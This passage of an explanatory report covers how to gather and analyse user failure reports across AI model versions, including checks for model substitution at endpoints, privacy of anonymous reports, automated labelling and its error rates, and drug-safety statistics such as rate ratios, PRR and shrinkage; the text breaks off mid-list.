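Legitimate differences in settings make mixing much harder to detect. An auditor following *API-TAIL* first measures how unlikely each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. She then finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch, which removes most of the effect of ordinary settings. Finally, she counts the answers that remain very unlikely. To set the alarm threshold, she runs the real model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With 200 requests, the test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest endpoints. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests, calibrated on the same configurations, never detected a 10% mixture in the main comparison, although this is the company's evaluation of its own method.

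The test is worst at telling apart successive versions of the same model, which is the distinction that someone sorting reports by version most often needs to make. When 10% of answers came from the previous release of the same model at the same size, the test detected the substitution between 0% and 69% of the time, depending on the set-up. It detected every other substitute at least 73% of the time.

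All of these tests need a trusted source of the model's answers, and outsiders don't have the weights of Claude or ChatGPT. They can still compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones, which shows whether something changed but not what. Chauvin and colleagues do this cheaply with prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are nearly tied, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. They sent short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced different first tokens. They sampled each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference, then three times a day for 23 days. Eight of the 53 endpoints they monitored showed a lasting change.

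Checking an endpoint every hour this way would have cost about $0.52 a year, but the endpoints were all cheap. The method fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then invisible. It also reacts to changes in hardware or the system prompt, not only in the weights. *You've Changed* (2025) examines a further problem, that a model may change while the tester is still collecting answers, so one sample mixes answers from two models. Small daily samples make this less likely. When the version is unknown, an outside collector who monitors an endpoint daily can instead label each report with the period between two detected changes.

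### Anonymous reports

People may not report a failure if doing so reveals that they asked about an illness or used AI at work without permission. Only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues studied accept anonymous reports. A request identifier makes reports useful but also links them to an account in the provider's logs. A collector has three main ways to handle this.

| | Full anonymity | Pseudonymous key | Join the fields, then delete the identity |
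|---|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Missing or guessed | Complete | Complete |
| Two reports from one person | Look like two people | Recognisable | Look like two people |
| Follow-up questions | Not possible | Possible if the collector keeps a way to reply | Not possible after deletion |
| Who could identify the reporter | Someone who recognises the story | Also anyone who can link the key to the person | Someone who recognises the story or a rare combination of fields |

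A fully anonymous report contains no account or request identifier, so nobody can look up the configuration. A pseudonymous key is a code that stands for a person and stays the same across their reports. Longpre and colleagues use a one-way hash, a code that software can calculate from an email address but can't turn back into one. Anyone with a list of addresses could still calculate each one's code and look for a match, so the calculation should include a secret that analysts don't have.

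With the third method, a program looks up the request identifier, copies the technical fields into the report, and then deletes the identifier and the account name. Analysts see the full configuration but not who sent the report. This protects the reporter from analysts and outsiders more than from the provider, which could still match the report's time and text with its own logs until it deletes those logs. Deleting the identifier also means that nobody can later look up a field the program did not copy.

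Losing the ability to recognise duplicates matters most when there are few reports. Twelve reports of a rare failure are fairly strong evidence if they come from twelve people, but much weaker if one person sent them all. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood a system, and suggested software that recognises similar texts. Such software helps merge duplicates, but it can't distinguish one person who reports twice from two people who had the same experience.

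A reasonable compromise is to join the fields, delete the account name and keep a pseudonymous key that changes every month. Analysts can then count people within a month but can't build a long history of anyone. For follow-up questions, the collector can give each reporter a random case number and a web page where she can answer without leaving an address. Many people will never return to the page, so the initial report form should ask for anything essential, such as permission to keep the transcript.

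### Rare combinations and small groups

A record can identify someone without containing a name. Suppose users of an AI legal assistant send 20,000 reports, and the collector publishes a table of them by version, region and purpose. If a tenth of the reports concern a preview version, that is 2,000 reports. If 0.5% of those come from Iceland, that leaves 10, and if a tenth of these concern family law, that leaves one. Someone who knows which family lawyer in Reykjavík has access to the preview now knows that she complained. If the table includes severity or the time of the report, they also know how serious her complaint was or when she made it.

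One remedy is to publish only groups with at least, say, ten reports a week. This hides the lawyer, but it also hides small defects. If a defect raises a group's reports from one a week to four, the group still never appears in the weekly table. Adding up three weeks of reports makes the group visible, but later. Combining it with nine similar regions makes the increase visible at once, but as a rise from 10 reports to 13, which looks like ordinary variation.

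The other remedy is to add a random number to every count before publishing it. In differential privacy, the standard way to do this, the collector chooses a number *ε* and adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/*ε*. Adding or removing any one report then changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. With *ε* = 0.5, that factor is about 1.65 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8.

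Noise of this size hardly affects large groups. If a group normally produces 100 reports a week, chance variation has a standard deviation of about 10, and the noise raises it to 10.4, so a rise to 130 still stands out. In a group that normally produces one report, the noise raises the standard deviation from about 1 to 3, so a rise to four reports is only one standard deviation instead of three.

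The collector should therefore apply both remedies only to tables it publishes or shares, and let a few analysts work with exact counts. It can restrict access to those counts, much as Anthropic already limits its engineers' access to conversations. Longpre and colleagues similarly send full technical details to developers but only public information to incident databases.

The noise protects a single report, but a person may send several. To protect the person, a collector has to limit how many reports each person can add to the table, and it can't enforce that limit when every report is fully anonymous.

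## Sorting free-text reports into failures that can be counted

The software can fill in a report's technical fields, but the description of the failure is free text and often vague. Suppose someone who uses an AI assistant to do her accounts reports only that "it got dumber". Nobody can tell from this whether she met the same failure as the person who wrote "useless since the update", but a few follow-up questions can settle it.

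| Question | Answer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| What did you ask for? | A table of twelve invoices with a total | The task |
| What was wrong? | The total said €2,310, but the amounts add up to €2,640 | An error that someone else can check |
| Were the amounts in the table right? | Yes | Rules out a misread invoice |
| When did it last work? | On Friday 28 August | A date to compare with releases |
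| How often has it failed since? | On two Fridays out of three | A rough frequency |
| May we keep the conversation? | Yes | A request that engineers can rerun |

The questions have turned "It got dumber" into "the total differs from the sum of the amounts", which an analyst can look for in other reports. None of them is about why the model failed, because a user can see that a total is wrong but can only guess at the cause. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, recommend asking how the output is wrong when the task is complex, and asking why only when the error is obvious, such as a picture put in the wrong class.

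Many people won't answer follow-up questions. Their reports belong in an "unclear" category, which the analyst should still count.

### Spam and duplicates

The collector first removes spam, such as advertisements and empty messages. It should apply the same filter to reports about every version and save the messages it removes, because a filter that discards short, angry messages would also discard reports such as "it got dumber".

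Reports with the same request identifier concern the same answer, so they count as one case. Reports from one conversation usually count as one case too, since later answers often repeat an early mistake. When different people send nearly identical reports, they may have had the same experience or copied a popular post, so the analyst should mark the reports as similar without merging them.

Without such rules, a few sources can dominate the count. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Hunt, Glerum and colleagues, 2009) describes Windows Error Reporting, which collected billions of error reports from about a billion computers in ten years. In February 2007, malware made the Windows desktop repeatedly crash and restart, and reports rose to almost 1.2 million a day. These reports came from relatively few computers, one of which sent 27,000.

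### How Windows sorts crashes

When a program crashes, Windows labels the report with the program's name, the component that failed and the position within that component of the instruction where it stopped. Reports with the same label go into the same "bucket". Microsoft's servers can then apply more than 500 rules to a record of the computer's memory to work out which function probably caused the crash. They give each function that was running a priority from 0 to 5 and select the one with the highest. Routines that only copy memory get 0, because they are never the root cause. Programmers usually start with the fullest buckets, and in an internal test of Office 2010 the top 20 bugs accounted for 30–50% of all reports.

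Ideally, every bug would have one bucket to itself, but *Debugging in the (Very) Large* says that no known method achieves this. One bug may be split over many buckets. Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2020) gives the example of a label that includes a timestamp. A bug that occurs tens of thousands of times a day then fills tens of thousands of buckets with one report each, and none is large enough for anyone to notice. Unrelated bugs may also end up in the same bucket. Some programs passed every unexpected error through a single function, so Windows attributed all of the errors to that function and grouped them together.

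Microsoft could tolerate some buckets that mixed two bugs, because reports of the second kept arriving after programmers fixed the first. Mixing does more harm when analysts compare versions. If a new version fixes one failure and worsens another in the same bucket, the total number of reports may not change.

A wrong answer doesn't come with anything like a crash label. When a model gives a wrong total, it does the same kind of arithmetic as when it gives a right one and finishes normally, so no instruction marks where it went wrong. The wrong total doesn't identify the defect either, because one defect can produce many different totals and different defects can produce the same total. Faults in the serving system are a partial exception, because a timeout or server error often leaves a code that engineers can use to sort reports as they would crashes.

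Even with ordinary software, users' descriptions are less useful than automatic records. Programmers at Microsoft were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug reported by Windows as one reported by a person. Hunt and colleagues attribute this to people being able to describe only the symptoms.

### Grouping reports by meaning

For wrong answers, analysts therefore have to sort by what users wrote. Cabrera and colleagues built Deblinder, an early tool for this. They trained an image model to detect eyeglasses with over 99% accuracy, then paid crowdworkers to look at pictures it had got wrong and say why. Workers wrote 163 reports about this model and 55 about a model that captions pictures. Deblinder extracted key phrases from the reports and placed them on a map, with similar ones such as "frames" and "rims" close together.

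Ten AI practitioners, eight of them doctoral students, tried Deblinder on the eyeglass reports. Seven suspected that the model failed on glasses with thin, clear or no rims, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected hidden eyes. All ten had read the same reports, so some agreement was to be expected. The reports also covered only failures, so the model might still have been right about most people with clear frames. Deblinder therefore let the practitioners run the model on new pictures, or darken the frames in an existing one and see whether the model's answer changed.

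Cabrera and colleagues then retrained the model with 673 extra pictures chosen to cover the most common suspicions. At almost every training set size, it did better than a model retrained with 644 ordinary extra pictures, although the benefit shrank as the set grew. This is fairly good evidence that the practitioners had found real weaknesses. But the crowdworkers only had to explain errors that the researchers already knew about, whereas users of a real product have to notice errors themselves.

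Language models can now do much of the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how Anthropic's tool groups conversations:

1. A model summarises each conversation by answering a question, such as what the user wants.
2. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. A method called k-means sorts the summaries into *k* groups. It places *k* centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
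4. A model reads samples from each group, gives the group a title and arranges the groups under broader headings.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. When the method is applied to reports, the question asked in the first step largely determines which reports are grouped together. Asking about the topic would put wrong totals in invoices under accounting and wrong totals in recipes under cooking, so the collector should ask what the user says was wrong with the answer. The analyst also has to choose *k*, which brings back the problem with buckets, because a large *k* tends to split one failure and a small *k* tends to merge several.

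Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented chats under the right one of 20 broad topics, and 84% in a similar test with chats about harmful subjects. People checked 5,904 assignments and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there. These are good results, but they concern topics, and a single defect is usually much narrower. Tamkin and colleagues warn that several groups may describe the same behaviour and that the method is not useful for rare behaviour. They treat the groups as leads to investigate.

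Later work found similar mismatches when models sorted failures. *LOGOS* (2025) compared machine-made groups with a human-written list of ways AI agents fail. Loss of conversation history was split across two groups, conversation resets had no group, and one group covered parts of three items on the list. An analyst who is unsure whether to merge two groups should keep them separate, because their counts are easy to combine later, while splitting a group means rereading its reports. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) gives the same instruction to a model that merges similar failure labels.

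### Writing the case definition

A group of similar reports suggests a failure, but an analyst needs a written rule to decide which reports count. A case definition for the wrong totals might read:

- **Confirmed case:** the answer contains a list of amounts and a total, and the total differs from their sum by more than rounding.
- **Possible case:** the user says that a total was wrong, but the report contains no figures to check.
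- **Not a case:** the model misread an amount but added correctly, or the user dislikes the layout of the table.

The definition describes the symptom and leaves out any suspected cause, because the cause is not yet known. It also leaves out the version, because the analyst wants to compare versions later. Separating confirmed from possible cases shows how much of the count depends on unverified reports. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts how often people question or dispute an assistant's answer, and states that this measure does not show whether the user was right.

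How narrowly to define a failure is a matter of judgement. Three of Deblinder's ten testers were unsure about this, and one hesitated between "face is obstructed" and "hair is covering their face". Another started with a broad definition and narrowed it when tests did not support it.

One report can also describe several failures. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) sorted 621 complaints about voice models into 25 categories, and a complaint could belong to more than one. When categories overlap like this, their counts add up to more than the number of complaints.

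### Labelling the reports and checking the labels

People can label a few hundred reports by hand. For *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, researchers labelled 705 user-reported failures this way. They first discussed 50 failures until they agreed on what each category meant, and then two people labelled every failure independently. They chose not to use a language model, partly because a diagnosis often depended on clues scattered through logs and long discussions.

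With tens of thousands of reports, a model has to do most of the labelling, and people check a sample. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 incident reports, mostly about security, into 20 categories. A reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents from the text alone before seeing the models' votes, to avoid being influenced by them. Precision, the share of a category's labels that are correct, ranged from 13% to 93%. It was lowest for attacks on databases of embeddings, which the models confused with attacks on training data.

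The labeller's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on any one type of failure. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a model agreed with a human 88% of the time on whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. But when it labelled a conversation as mainly self-expression, it was right only 35% of the time, and the researchers treat its count of these conversations as a noisy upper bound.

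Simple agreement is especially misleading for rare failures. If 1% of reports concern wrong totals, a labeller that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human reader 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. For the labeller that flags nothing, both are 0.99 and kappa is zero. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compared automatic labels with final human labels for 300 failed answers, using six failure types. The labels matched 51% of the time, with a kappa of 0.355. The task was also hard for people, who had to resolve 87 disagreements among themselves.

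### What labelling errors cost

Suppose 10,000 reports arrive in a month and 100 of them concern wrong totals. A labelling model finds 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. The next month, the number of reports that concern wrong totals doubles to 200.

| True cases | Cases found | Wrong flags | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| 200 | 160 | 490 | 650 |

The doubling looks like a rise of 13%. Finding every true case would increase the apparent rise only to 16%. If the model still found 80% of true cases but wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the other reports, the apparent rise would be 61%. For a rare failure, reducing wrong flags matters much more than finding the missing cases. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a model to find mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports. It warns that when about one record in 1,000 is a true case, any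 labeller that is not nearly perfect on the others produces more wrong flags than there are true cases.

An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the count. The usual method is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *θ* is the true share of reports that are cases, *p* is the share of reports flagged, *q*₁ is the share of true cases that the labeller flags, and *q*₀ is the share of other reports that it does not flag. In the first month this gives (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.01, or 100 reports. In the second month it gives 200.

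The correction works only if the analyst knows the rate of wrong flags very precisely. If she estimates it at 4.5% instead of 5%, the formula gives 166 cases for the first month. At 5.5% it gives 34, and at 6% it gives a negative number. To measure the rate to within half a percentage point, people would have to label about 7,300 reports that are not cases. Real checks are often far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested its labeller on 94 negative examples and found three wrong flags, which is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 9%. That range may be narrow enough for a common category, but not for one that makes up 1 report in 100.

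Having people read all 575 flagged reports takes less work. They would find 80 true cases in the first month and 160 in the second, which would show the doubling. The model still misses a fifth of the cases, but the comparison holds if it misses the same share each month. That is hard to verify because only 20 of the 9,425 unflagged reports are true cases, so someone who reads 200 of them will probably find none. By the rule of three, finding none in 200 would still be consistent with as many as about 140 missed cases.

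A labeller may miss a failure if its list has no category for it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's AI agent, which takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the automatic check flagged none. In a set of 220 conversations, the model that scored them wrote 114 notes about faulty baskets or order confirmations. It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it scored 113 of these problems under brand voice. The automatic check didn't use the scores. No formula can recover the number of cases from zero flags, so a labeller needs an "other" category, and somebody has to read what ends up in it.

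### Keeping the counts comparable

When engineers change the rule that labels crashes, the old bucket stops filling and a new one grows, so one bug seems to have vanished and another to have appeared. Microsoft calls this "failure shift". Changing a case definition or updating the labelling model can have the same effect on user reports. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports describe a real case of the failure, and the model flags 80 of them both before and after an update. If the update cuts the share of other reports flagged by mistake from 5% to 3%, total flags fall from 575 to 377. Anyone who didn't know about the update would think the failure had become about a third less common.

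Before comparing versions, the analyst should settle on the definition of each failure, the labelling prompt and the exact version of the labelling model. If any of these changes, she should relabel the old reports under the new rules. Microsoft did this with its crash reports by rerunning revised rules on stored records.

Even a labeller that never changes may do better on one version's reports than on another's, for example because the new version writes longer answers in which errors are harder to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using the same error rates for several models assumes that the labeller behaves the same on all of them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends measuring those rates on a sample drawn the same way as the data. For user reports, this means checking a random sample from each version,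 preferably without telling the checkers which version it came from.

An analyst can't test a definition on the same reports that suggested it. Suppose there are 200 groups of 20 reports, and two equally good versions each receive half of all reports. Chance alone will give the new version 15 or more of the 20 reports in about four of the groups. If the analyst notices one of these groups, writes a definition to fit it and counts the same reports again, she will find the same excess. The more groups she looks through, the more of these chance excesses she will find. She should write the definition from one month's reports and test it on the next month's, when an excess that arose by chance will probably disappear. If she can't wait, she can split one month's reports in half at random before looking at them, keeping all of a person's reports in the same half.

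## Comparing report rates between versions

After analysts count the reports of a failure under a fixed definition, they can check whether it is more common on one version than another. Suppose a developer runs two versions side by side for a month, and users report invented citations, which are references to books or articles that don't exist.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 40 million | 10 million |
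| All reports | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Reports of invented citations | 200 | 150 |

Version A has more reports of invented citations than version B, but people used it four times as much. Users reported 5 invented citations per million conversations with A and 15 per million with B, so B's rate is three times as high.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count of reports depends on how often the failure occurs, how much people use the system, and how likely they are to report what they see. Dividing the count by the amount of use corrects for differences in use, but any difference in how likely people are to report needs a separate correction.

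### Choosing the unit of exposure

The result also depends on whether the analyst divides by users, conversation length or requests for sources. These could give different results if A's conversations came from 8 million users and B's from one million, B's conversations were twice as long, and B's users asked for sources more often.

| Unit of exposure | Version A | Version B | Reports per million, A | Reports per million, B | Ratio |
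|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8 million | 1 million | 25 | 150 | 6 |
| Conversations | 40 million | 10 million | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Requests | 240 million | 120 million | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Conversations in which the user wanted sources | 2 million | 1.5 million | 100 | 100 | 1 |

All four ratios are correct, but they measure different things. The first compares how many reports each version's users send in a month, and B's users send more partly because they each hold twice as many conversations. The last counts only the conversations in which the failure could have occurred, so it is the best guide to whether B is worse at citing. On these figures B isn't worse, and the remaining difference comes from its users asking for sources more often.

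Counting such conversations takes extra work, because a person or a program has to identify them. If the developer can't do that, it can count all conversations or requests instead, provided people use both versions for much the same things.

For an AI agent that carries out long tasks, report rates are usually best calculated per task. If two versions each fail one task in 100, but the first takes ten requests per task and the second takes twenty, the second appears to fail half as often per request, although its users are no better off.

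Users are the better unit for harm that builds up over time, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot. Estimates for users and messages can differ a great deal, because one message showing signs of harm is enough to count a user, however many other messages that person sends. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs.

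Drug companies also have to choose a denominator when they don't know how many patients took a medicine. According to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2005), the FDA, the US drug regulator, recommends that companies estimating this number explain in detail why they chose their denominator. Analysts of AI reports should also explain their choice, and should make it before seeing which denominator gives the most striking ratio.

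From here on, assume that people use A and B in the same way, so every unit gives a ratio of 3.

### Three ways to compare the versions

The *rate ratio* is one version's report rate divided by the other's. For invented citations, it is (150 / 10 million) / (200 / 40 million) = 3, with a 95% interval of about 2.4 to 3.7.

Drug-safety analysts often have no exposure data, so they compare shares of reports instead. This is called *disproportionality*, and the usual table has four cells:

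| | Invented citations | All other failures | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | *a* = 150 | *b* = 2,850 | 3,000 |
| Version A | *c* = 200 | *d* = 7,800 | 8,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the share that invented citations take of each version's reports:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 5% / 2.5% = 2

To find its 95% interval, the analyst works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

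√(1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) + 1/*c* − 1/(*c* + *d*)) ≈ 0.106

Multiplying this by 1.96 and undoing the logarithm gives a factor of 1.23. Dividing and multiplying 2 by that factor gives an interval of about 1.6 to 2.5, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares reports of invented citations with reports of everything else:

ROR = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*) = (150 / 2,850) / (200 / 7,800) ≈ 2.05

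The rate ratio of 3 and the PRR of 2 are consistent. The rate of citation reports is the rate of all reports multiplied by the share that concern citations. Per million conversations, that is 200 × 2.5% = 5 citation reports for A and 300 × 5% = 15 for B. B's overall report rate is 1.5 times A's, and its share of citation reports is twice A's, which is the PRR, so the rate ratio is 1.5 × 2 = 3.

The split helps an analyst decide what to investigate. The doubled share suggests something specific to citations. The 1.5-fold rise in all reports may mean that B is worse in general, or only that its users complain more readily.

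The ROR similarly equals the rate ratio divided by the ratio of report rates for other failures. Other failures are reported 195 times per million conversations on A and 285 times on B, a ratio of 1.46, so the ROR is 3 / 1.46 = 2.05. In effect, the calculation uses reports of other failures as a stand-in for exposure. If those reports were equally common on both versions, the ROR would equal the rate ratio.

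The PRR and ROR are close here because few of the reports are about citations. If 60% of the reports on one version and 30% on the other were about citations, the PRR would still be 2 but the ROR would be 3.5.

### What shares of reports can't show

The FDA routinely uses disproportionality, but explains in a white paper on its data mining that the associations it finds are statistical and cannot be read as showing cause or risk. According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, one reason is that a database of reports contains nothing about people who took the drug and had no problem.

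Even so, comparing report rates can reveal an important difference. For over 60 years, doctors had used two drugs, propylthiouracil and methimazole, interchangeably to treat children with an overactive thyroid. When FDA scientists compared reports on the two drugs, they found strong signals of severe liver injury for propylthiouracil but not for methimazole. They had expected the propylthiouracil result but were surprised by the methimazole one. Two versions of a model are a similar case because people use them for much the same purposes.

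But comparing shares doesn't show that a version is worse if every kind of report increases by the same factor. Suppose version C handles 10 million conversations and gets every kind of report three times as often per conversation as version A. It receives 6,000 reports, 150 of them about invented citations. That is 2.5% of its reports, the same share as on A, so the PRR is 1 even though the rate ratio is 3.

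An improvement can also look like a defect. Suppose version D invents citations exactly as often as A but has half as many of every other failure. In 10 million conversations, it receives 50 reports about citations and 975 about everything else. Citations make up 4.9% of its reports, and the PRR is almost 2. An analyst who saw only the shares might flag a citation problem in D, even though D is better than A overall.

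A large number of unrelated complaints can completely hide a defect in the PRR. If B's users sent another 3,000 reports because they disliked its new tone, citations would fall from 5% to 2.5% of B's reports and the PRR would drop from 2 to 1, although the rate ratio for citations would still be 3. To check for this, the analyst can remove the complaints about tone from both versions' reports and recalculate the PRR.

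A bad version in the comparison group has the same effect. Suppose the analyst compares B with the combined reports from A and an older version, and 300 of the older version's 2,000 reports concern invented citations. The comparison group then has 500 such reports out of 10,000, or 5%, the same rate as B's.

Drug-safety analysts call this kind of distortion *masking*. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* measured it in reports of a disease in which bone tissue dies. A few groups of drugs accounted for tens of thousands of these reports, which raised the background rate against which every other drug was compared. When the researchers removed those groups, 43 additional associations crossed the threshold for a signal.

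*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. This is less reassuring for AI models, because a developer may have only two or three versions to compare, whereas a drug database covers thousands of products and a single product seldom dominates the background.

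A developer who knows the exposure should therefore calculate both the rate ratio and a measure of disproportionality. An outside collector who has only reports can calculate disproportionality if each report includes the model version, but can't tell whether a version is worse in general.

### Ratios from a few reports

Ratios become unstable when there are few reports. Suppose users send only three reports of another failure, such as tables missing their last column, and all three concern B. A has none, so calculating the PRR would require dividing by zero.

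B received 3,000 of the 11,000 reports across the two versions. If the failure had nothing to do with the version, each report of it would have a 3/11 chance of coming from B, and all three would come from B about 2% of the time. With 500 such rare failures in the database, about ten would show this pattern by chance.

Many analysts therefore *shrink* ratios towards 1, which means that they move a ratio towards "no difference" by an amount that depends on how little evidence supports it. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, proposed a simple way to do this. *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors*, which applies the method to cancer drugs, gives the formula as

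shrunk ratio = (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)

The expected number is the version's share of all reports multiplied by the number of reports of that failure. For the lost columns, it is 3,000 / 11,000 × 3 = 0.82. The raw ratio is 3 / 0.82 = 3.7, and the shrunk ratio is 3.5 / 1.32 = 2.7. The same method gives a lower 95% limit of about 0.6, so the three reports are compatible with no difference between versions.

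For invented citations, the expected number of reports on B is 3,000 / 11,000 × 350 = 95.5. The raw ratio of observed to expected reports is 150 / 95.5 = 1.57, and shrinkage changes it by less than 0.01. The lower limit is about 1.3. The ratio is below the PRR of 2 because the expected number includes B's own reports, whereas the PRR compares B only with A.

The FDA's routine method shrinks ratios much more strongly. According to its white paper, a drug-event combination with only one report can have a raw ratio of 10,000 and still get a score close to 1. A combination with four reports can produce a clear signal much more easily. This shrinkage also means that a real but rare defect will take longer to stand out. If a failure could seriously hurt someone, an analyst should read the three reports, whatever their ratio.

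There is no agreed threshold for a signal. *Adverse events of hepatic anti-fibrotic agents* requires at least three reports and a PRR above 2, and the PRR for B's citations is just too low. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* requires a PRR of at least 3, among other conditions. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* requires three reports and an ROR whose lower 95% limit exceeds 1, and B passes with a lower limit of about 1.7. The same 150 reports would be a signal in the third study but not in the first two. The choice of threshold mostly depends on how many false leads the analysts have time to follow.

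### Matching the groups to the defect

So far the groups have been whole versions, which can hide a defect that affects only some of the traffic. Suppose failures normally occur in 1% of conversations, and a badly configured cluster of servers raises this to 11%. If the cluster handles 0.8% of the traffic, the overall rate becomes

0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 11% = 1.08%

To see how hard this is to detect, suppose people score random conversations as failures or successes, and so measure the failure rate without relying on users' reports. For a 5% two-sided test with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real), the number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

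*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen significance level and power. With rates of 1% and 1.08%, *n* is about 250,000. Inside the faulty cluster, the rates are 1% and 11%, and the formula gives 85. The formula slightly underestimates *n* for such small samples, so about 90 is safer.

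| Traffic compared | Share handled by the faulty cluster | Failure rate | Scored conversations needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole version | 0.8% | 1.08% | 250,000 |
| One region | 10% | 2% | 2,300 |
| The faulty cluster | 100% | 11% | 90 |

The difference is so large because *n* depends on the square of the gap between the rates. Spreading a defect over ten times as much traffic makes the gap ten times smaller and multiplies the sample needed by up to 100. Even a rough match helps. In the middle row, an analyst who groups by region without suspecting the cluster needs about a hundredth as many conversations as one who compares whole versions.

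Grouping by the wrong field doesn't help. If every app build sends 0.8% of its requests to the faulty cluster, every build has the same failure rate of 1.08%, and each group is smaller than the ungrouped data.

Dividing the reports by every field at once, as an analyst who doesn't know where the defect is might want to do, produces very small groups. Ten regions, five app builds and three levels of reasoning effort make 150 combinations, so B's 150 citation reports average one per combination. Most groups would contain none, one or two reports, and the largest would often be large by chance.

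Starting with one field at a time is usually better. That gives only 18 groups, with an average of 15 reports per region, 30 per build and 50 per level of reasoning effort. If one region stands out, the analyst can divide it by app build. As with a case definition, the analyst needs fresh data to confirm a group found this way.

*Partial pooling* allows somewhat finer groups. It estimates each group's rate as a compromise between the group's own reports and the average of all groups:

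pooled ratio = (observed + *k*) / (expected + *k*)

The expected number is how many reports the group would receive at the average rate, given its exposure. The shrinkage formula has the same form, with *k* fixed at 0.5. In partial pooling, the analyst estimates *k* from how much the groups really differ.

Suppose each of fifty groups expects about ten reports. Even if all the groups were equally good, chance would give their ratios of observed to expected reports a variance of about 1/10. If the actual variance is 0.3, the remaining 0.2 reflects real differences, and *k* is 1 / 0.2 = 5. Adding *k* to both counts gives a group with 30 reports where ten were expected a ratio of 35 / 15 = 2.3. A smaller group with three reports where one was expected gets 8 / 6 = 1.3. Both groups have a raw ratio of 3, but the larger group's ratio is based on much more evidence.

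Partial pooling works best when groups all differ somewhat from one another. It works less well when one group is broken and the others are alike, which is common with server faults. If 49 of 50 groups are normal and one has three times the expected reports, the extra variance is only about 2² / 50 = 0.08. That makes *k* about 12.5 and reduces the faulty group's ratio from 3 to 1.9. The group still ranks first, but an analyst who acts only on ratios above 2 would miss it, so she should also check the original counts.

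### Estimating harm and exposure from outside

Researchers, journalists and regulators rarely know how much people use each version, so some look for a substitute. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses official records of the miles autonomous cars have driven in California to measure exposure to crashes. For deepfakes, it estimates how many people have the necessary software from the "stars" that programmers give popular projects on the website GitHub. Miles measure use fairly directly, but stars are a much weaker proxy because someone can star a project without running it, or run it without starring it.

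Mengesha and colleagues offer a more general method, which compares two periods instead of two versions. They estimate harm and exposure separately so that increased use isn't mistaken for greater danger.

The analyst first writes a question with four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. For citations, the question might be "Among conversations with version B in which the user asks for sources, how many per month contain an invented citation?" The subject and opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm.

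She then estimates both quantities for each period from the best evidence available, ideally an authoritative source such as an official crash register. If there is none, she combines partial sources such as surveys, web traffic and company statements. If those don't support even a rough figure, she asks experts for a plausible range. For the harm, she can get a minimum by counting the cases in databases of news reports.

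Finally, she compares the growth of harm with the growth of exposure. There are four possible results:

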